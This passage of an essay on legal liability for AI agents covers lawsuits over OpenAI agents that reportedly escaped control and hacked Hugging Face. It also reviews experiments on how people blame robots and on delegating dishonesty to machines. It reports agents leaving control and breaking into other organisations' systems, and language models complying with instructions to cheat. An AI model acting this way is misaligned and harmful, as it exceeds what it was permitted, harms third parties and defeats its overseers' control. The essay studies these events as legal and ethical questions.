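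Lawyers also disagree about what recklessness means. Ryan Calo, another law professor, thinks a criminal case would probably fail because a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would happen and going ahead anyway. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that is close to acting knowingly, and recklessness requires much less certainty. OpenAI's internal records from May and June might contain evidence of recklessness. OpenAI says it didn't yet understand what the warning signs meant. If that is true of everyone who saw them, the fault was negligence.

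Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at a software company, compares the situation to keeping a tiger without a lock on the cage. The owner didn't want it to hurt anybody but knew that it could. Nelson is making a point about what companies knew, and he isn't sure that AI models are quite like tigers. American civil law is stricter than he suggests, since people who keep dangerous wild animals are usually liable for the harm the animals do even if the cage was securely locked.

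Matthew Tokson, also a law professor, says some people would like the same rule for AI agents that escape, while others would ask whether the company had been careless. Under strict liability, a victim wouldn't have to prove what anybody at OpenAI knew, and OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage. Jackson's reasons for accepting strict liability in minor criminal cases wouldn't support using it to convict someone of hacking.

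Negligence depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and foreseeability has become easier to prove. Calo expects the first company in court to argue that nothing like this had happened before, an argument that later companies won't be able to make.

### The lawsuits

Hugging Face had the best claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company wouldn't take legal action at that time. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

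On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on a state law that took effect in January. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

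The new law removes one way of creating a responsibility gap, because a company can no longer defend itself just by blaming the machine. It doesn't help LASST prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. But OpenAI could have known that without knowing that the agents were inside another company's computers, which it says it didn't know until 20 July. The law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, so LASST may have to explain how an attack on Hugging Face harmed LASST itself.

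California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided some of these difficulties when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that the company misled people about how safe it was, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which should be easier to prove than knowledge of the attack.

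*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He mentions 80 known incidents in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing. In one of them, in June, an agent got into Australian government websites. An incident like that makes the July attack look foreseeable only if OpenAI found out about it in time.

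The number of wrongdoers could affect the penalties too. California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Each defendant would owe $2,500 for the attack if a court treated it as one violation, but $1.75 million if the court counted a violation for every agent that took part. A court may well count something else, such as misleading statements, and that would be wise, because OpenAI could have done as much damage by running the same test with fewer agents.

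No court had ruled on California's claims by mid-November. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That argument may help OpenAI if it shows that even careful companies can't yet control their agents. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a company that knows nobody can reliably control such agents has a strong reason not to run hundreds of them with weakened safeguards.

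## Experiments on how people blame robots and their users

If the lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack reach juries, most jurors will know little about criminal law or language models. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on how such people judge machines. They usually give each participant a short invented story, called a vignette, change a few details at random and compare the average ratings, as Cameron and colleagues did in their study of unconscious bias.

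### A robot that knows the risk

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) tested whether people blame a robot because they think it knows what it is doing. They recruited 374 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 347 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. In half of the stories nobody is hurt, and in the other half many local people fall seriously ill.

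Jarvis comes in three versions. The simplest has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health, and it can't work out what people are thinking. A more capable version has the missing concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests hypotheses about people's thoughts. The most advanced version also has something like emotions. For example, it learns what distress is by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

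Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk, whether it acted wrongly and how much blame it deserved. Kneer and Stuart treat the knowledge rating as a measure of recklessness. Recklessness under the *Model Penal Code* also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, but a one in five chance of poisoning the neighbours is probably unjustifiable when the aim is to grow more potatoes.

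People thought the simplest robot knew much less about the danger than the other two, and they blamed it much less. The robot's abilities accounted for about 35% of the variation in ratings of knowledge and 13% of the variation in blame. Adding quasi-emotions made no significant difference to either. This might mean people don't think a wrongdoer needs feelings to be blamed, but the experiment didn't test this directly, because some readers may have assumed that both of the more capable robots had feelings.

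All three robots were aware of the same 20% chance of pollution, so readers seem to have decided that this awareness wasn't enough. It isn't clear how the robot in the story with no concept of pollution could be aware of that chance. But the readers' judgment makes some sense, because a robot that predicts a chemical will reach the groundwater doesn't know that it is endangering anyone unless it also knows that people can get ill.

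Kneer and Stuart think the important ability was understanding other minds. Their experiment can't establish this, because the more capable robots also had extra concepts and could hold a conversation. To test it, Kneer and Stuart would need to add these abilities one at a time.

Participants judged the act about equally wrong whichever robot did it, even though they didn't blame the simplest robot much. Kneer and Stuart find this curious, but people often judge small children the same way.

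The participants also rated the company for letting Jarvis manage the fields. They thought the company knew more about the danger, and acted more wrongly, when it used the simplest robot. The paper concludes that blame shifts from the owner to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated. However, the robot's sophistication accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much participants blamed the company, and the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055).

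Even if the effect is real, people may blame the company more for using the simplest robot because that choice was more careless, not because blame shifts to the company when the robot can't take it. Leaving dangerous chemicals to a machine that doesn't know what pollution is seems a worse decision than leaving them to one that does.

### The same act by a person, a company and a robot

In several studies by Bertram Malle and colleagues, roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming a machine, although Sparrow wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea of holding one responsible. Stuart and Kneer (2021) cite these studies in *Guilty Artificial Minds* and test whether people judge a robot by the same standard as a human.

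They used nearly the same story with 513 people. In this version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The fertiliser always pollutes the groundwater, and readers learn whether Jarvis knows this. Then either a dry season leaves the pollution concentrated and many people become ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does.

What Jarvis knew accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, compared with about 4% for the type of agent (robot, employee or company). People judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company in most versions, but they blamed a robot that knew about the pollution more than one that didn't. In this story, at least, people applied something close to the knowledge standard to a machine.

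They were much less willing to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, the average rating for wanting it was below the midpoint of the scale for all three agents. The distinction between knowing about harm and wanting it would matter in a case like Florida's, where an accomplice must intend the crime.

People sometimes say that a thermostat "knows" a room is cold without meaning it literally. To test whether participants were speaking this way about the robot, Stuart and Kneer showed them the story again with four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. In an early draft of the paper, they had predicted that people would be more likely to deny that the robot "really" knew, but the choice of words made no more difference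 to ratings of the robot than to ratings of the employee or the company.

They conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots. That may be true, but the test is weaker than it looks. Ratings of the statements with and without quotation marks had a correlation of 0.97, so many participants may not have noticed the quotation marks or may have seen no difference in meaning. Someone who thinks that Jarvis knew can also agree that he had information. A better test would have made people choose the one statement that best described Jarvis.

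It is also unclear what sort of knowledge people had in mind. The early draft discusses whether access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, which a robot might have, would be enough for guilt, but the experiment doesn't test this. In another study that Stuart and Kneer cite, about 60% of people said a particular robot had no mind. If the same people would still say it knew things, they may only mean that it had information and acted on it.

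The most surprising result was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm. People often blame someone more when a risk ends in disaster, so Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when somebody gets hurt, people want to find a human who can answer for it, and so they play down the robot's guilt. Participants could rate only Jarvis, so anyone who blamed the farming company instead could express this only by giving Jarvis a lower rating.

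The explanation is plausible and fits Sparrow's belief that the relatives of the dead are owed someone who can accept responsibility, but the evidence is mixed. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). The evidence was much stronger that the outcome affected ratings of the robot differently from those of the employee and the company (p < .001). But in the experiment with three versions of the robot, the outcome didn't significantly affect how much people blamed it.

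If the effect is real, people may be less likely to excuse companies in the worst cases than Stuart and Kneer had feared. A system that learns from criticism could also come to prefer actions that lead to disasters, if people blame it less for disasters than for lucky escapes.

### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robot advisers more than human advisers. The difference was more than half a standard deviation when the adviser had recommended doing nothing. It was about a quarter of a standard deviation when the adviser had recommended acting, small enough that there may have been no real difference.

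The robot was the only adviser in those stories, but a person and a machine often share control of a car. Awad and Levine (2020) ran five experiments using stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. In most of these stories, one driver steers while another monitors and takes over if necessary, and either can be a person or a machine.

In some of these stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup driver swerves into the pedestrian. People mostly blamed the backup driver, and it made little difference whether that was a person or a machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives average ratings from the first experiment on a 100-point scale that combines blame and causing the death. A human backup who made this mistake scored 87, and a machine scored 84.

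In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup does nothing, so both make a mistake. People blamed the human more. When the machine was the main driver, its blame score was 57 and the human backup's was 73. When the human was the main driver, his score was 78 and the machine's was 53. A machine in either role scored about 68 if the other driver was also a machine, so people blamed a machine less for the same mistake when the other driver was human. They rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they don't seem to have excused the machine because they expected less of it.

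The gap varied a lot between experiments. It was about 17 points in the first two, and less than 4 in one where the drivers had to choose between killing one person and killing five. It was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles about crashes in which both drivers were at fault. Awad and Levine then repeated that experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap fell to 2.6 points. That was still statistically significant (p = .003), but small enough that a juror might never notice it.

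People have reacted similarly to some real crashes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that neither the car nor its driver had detected, killing the driver. A rumour soon spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for it. Awad and Levine worry that when both the driver and the car make mistakes, juries would also be too lenient towards the manufacturer. The driver would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure. So they suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. Such rules might be a good idea, but a gap of 2.6 points isn't a strong argument for them.

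It also isn't obvious that people should blame the human and the machine equally. Both drivers in these stories make the same mistake, but if Sparrow is right that a machine can't be responsible for anything, then people blame the machine too much when they give it 57 points out of 100, and they don't blame the person too much. Some of them may have blamed the car when they meant its manufacturer, which would be more reasonable.

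The driver experiments also leave out differences between the people involved. *Who is responsible?* (2025) considers whether some humans escape blame more easily than others when a robot is involved, perhaps because of their place in a hierarchy. This would be worth testing after the Hugging Face attack, since the on-call staff had much less power than the managers who decided which safeguards to pay for.

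### Leaving the cheating to a machine

People may also think about blame before anything goes wrong. Awad and Levine suggest that drivers could learn to leave a car's mistakes uncorrected so that the blame falls on the car. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without telling it exactly what to do.

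They used a simple game in which people roll a die ten times and report the results. A reported one earns one cent, a two earns two cents, and so on up to six, so people can make more money by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own rolls or left the reporting to a machine. They had one of three ways to instruct it:

- writing a rule for what to report after each possible roll
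- choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, in which the reports were always honest, sometimes too high or always six
- setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

About 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the figures were almost the same among those who did.

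The 15% figure calls for some caution because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only full accuracy as honest. People choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Someone who chose the middle may have wanted a balance without thinking about what this meant for the reports. But the researchers also compared the numbers each method would have produced, and their main findings held, so confusion about the dial probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

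The dial can't have left most people truly ignorant. The machine could make more money in this game only by reporting false numbers, as anyone who thought about it for a moment would have realised. Under the *Model Penal Code*, being practically certain that the machine will report false numbers counts as knowledge, whether you write "report six" or turn a dial to "maximize profit". The dial just makes it easier to avoid thinking of yourself as a liar, because you never have to write the lie down.

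In business, a vague goal can leave real doubt about what the user expected the software to do. A landlord who tells software to maximise rent might expect it to find tenants faster or advertise better. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing program that was marketed as pursuing every chance to raise prices and that engaged in unlawful price fixing. If the law punishes only landlords who knew about the price fixing, landlords have a reason not to ask how the software works, just as a trading firm has a reason not to read its agent's logs.

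Courts could ask what a reasonable person would have expected the software to do with a vague goal, but they shouldn't treat every such goal as a sign of guilt. Managers often tell people to increase sales without wanting anyone to cheat, and much of the benefit of an AI agent comes from not having to specify every step.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt that people look for an excuse. The researchers expected more people to use the machine when they could give it examples or a general goal, but about half used it whichever method was available. Honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, even though the rules gave them almost no excuse. Handing over the task may in itself make cheating easier.

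Most people now give an AI system instructions in ordinary language, so a later experiment asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human helper and a machine. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for cheating, which is about the same as when people wrote rules and far less than when they set the dial. The experiment found no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human.

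When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human helpers refused, although they were paid to comply, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models, so newer ones may behave differently. Forcefully forbidding this specific kind of cheating reduced it the most, but usually didn't end it.

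If a clerk refuses to falsify a report and tells his manager why, the manager can't say later that he didn't realise what he was asking for. If software falsifies the report as instructed, the manager gets no such warning. A company that replaces its clerks with such software therefore loses some of the people who would have stopped the fraud and some of the evidence that anyone knew about it.

People may not hold the decision to delegate against each other. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants dealing with a language model behaved about as generously when the other person had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random. They also generally thought it acceptable to delegate openly. But the other person wasn't delegating to hide a fraud, and people might react very differently if they thought someone was.

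### What invented cases can tell a court

The experiments on blame recorded what people said about invented events, whereas the die-roll experiments recorded what people did for real money, though they could earn at most 60 cents from their ten rolls. Awad and Levine accept that using invented events could affect the results, but they point out that the largest known differences between how people respond to invented and real situations are in how they act, not in how they judge others.

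A more serious difference between these stories and a trial is that Stuart and Kneer told participants that Jarvis knew about the pollution. In the case of Mythos 5, the main dispute is over what the model believed. An experiment in which participants are told the answer can show how much knowledge matters to people once they accept that it was there, but not how well they would recognise it.

Jurors also have to reach a verdict together, after a judge tells them what the law means by knowledge or recklessness. They hear from experts, lawyers on both sides, and sometimes grieving relatives. All this could weaken or strengthen their first reactions. Even a reliable difference of a few points might change the verdict only in close cases.

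The word "blame" is also ambiguous. We might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without thinking the fire did anything wrong. Awad and Levine acknowledge that some participants may have blamed the car only in this sense. A high blame rating is therefore weak evidence that people think a machine deserves punishment.

The results may also be out of date. Kneer and Stuart published their experiments before ChatGPT existed, and people who had to imagine Jarvis in 2021 may since have used chatbots at work for years. Awad and Levine wondered whether their effect would last once machines became more familiar. The newer experiments can't settle this, because they measured how people used or responded to AI systems, not how much people blamed the systems. The studies of Jarvis and of the two-driver cars also tested only Americans, and people elsewhere may judge differently.

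None of these experiments could show what standard would be fair. The villagers who tried a herd of pigs as accomplices in 1379 might have rated the pigs as highly blameworthy. Stuart and Kneer accept that people could be wrong to blame machines, but think the habit may still acquire moral and legal significance if it becomes common enough. The habit could influence elections and verdicts, which is a good reason to study it, but a court would need another argument for following it.

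Researchers could make the experiments more useful to courts by not telling participants what the machine knew. They could give mock jurors part of the Mythos 5 transcript and ask them first what the model believed and then how much it was to blame. They could also show half of the jurors the results of the re-runs to find out whether such evidence changes their answers.
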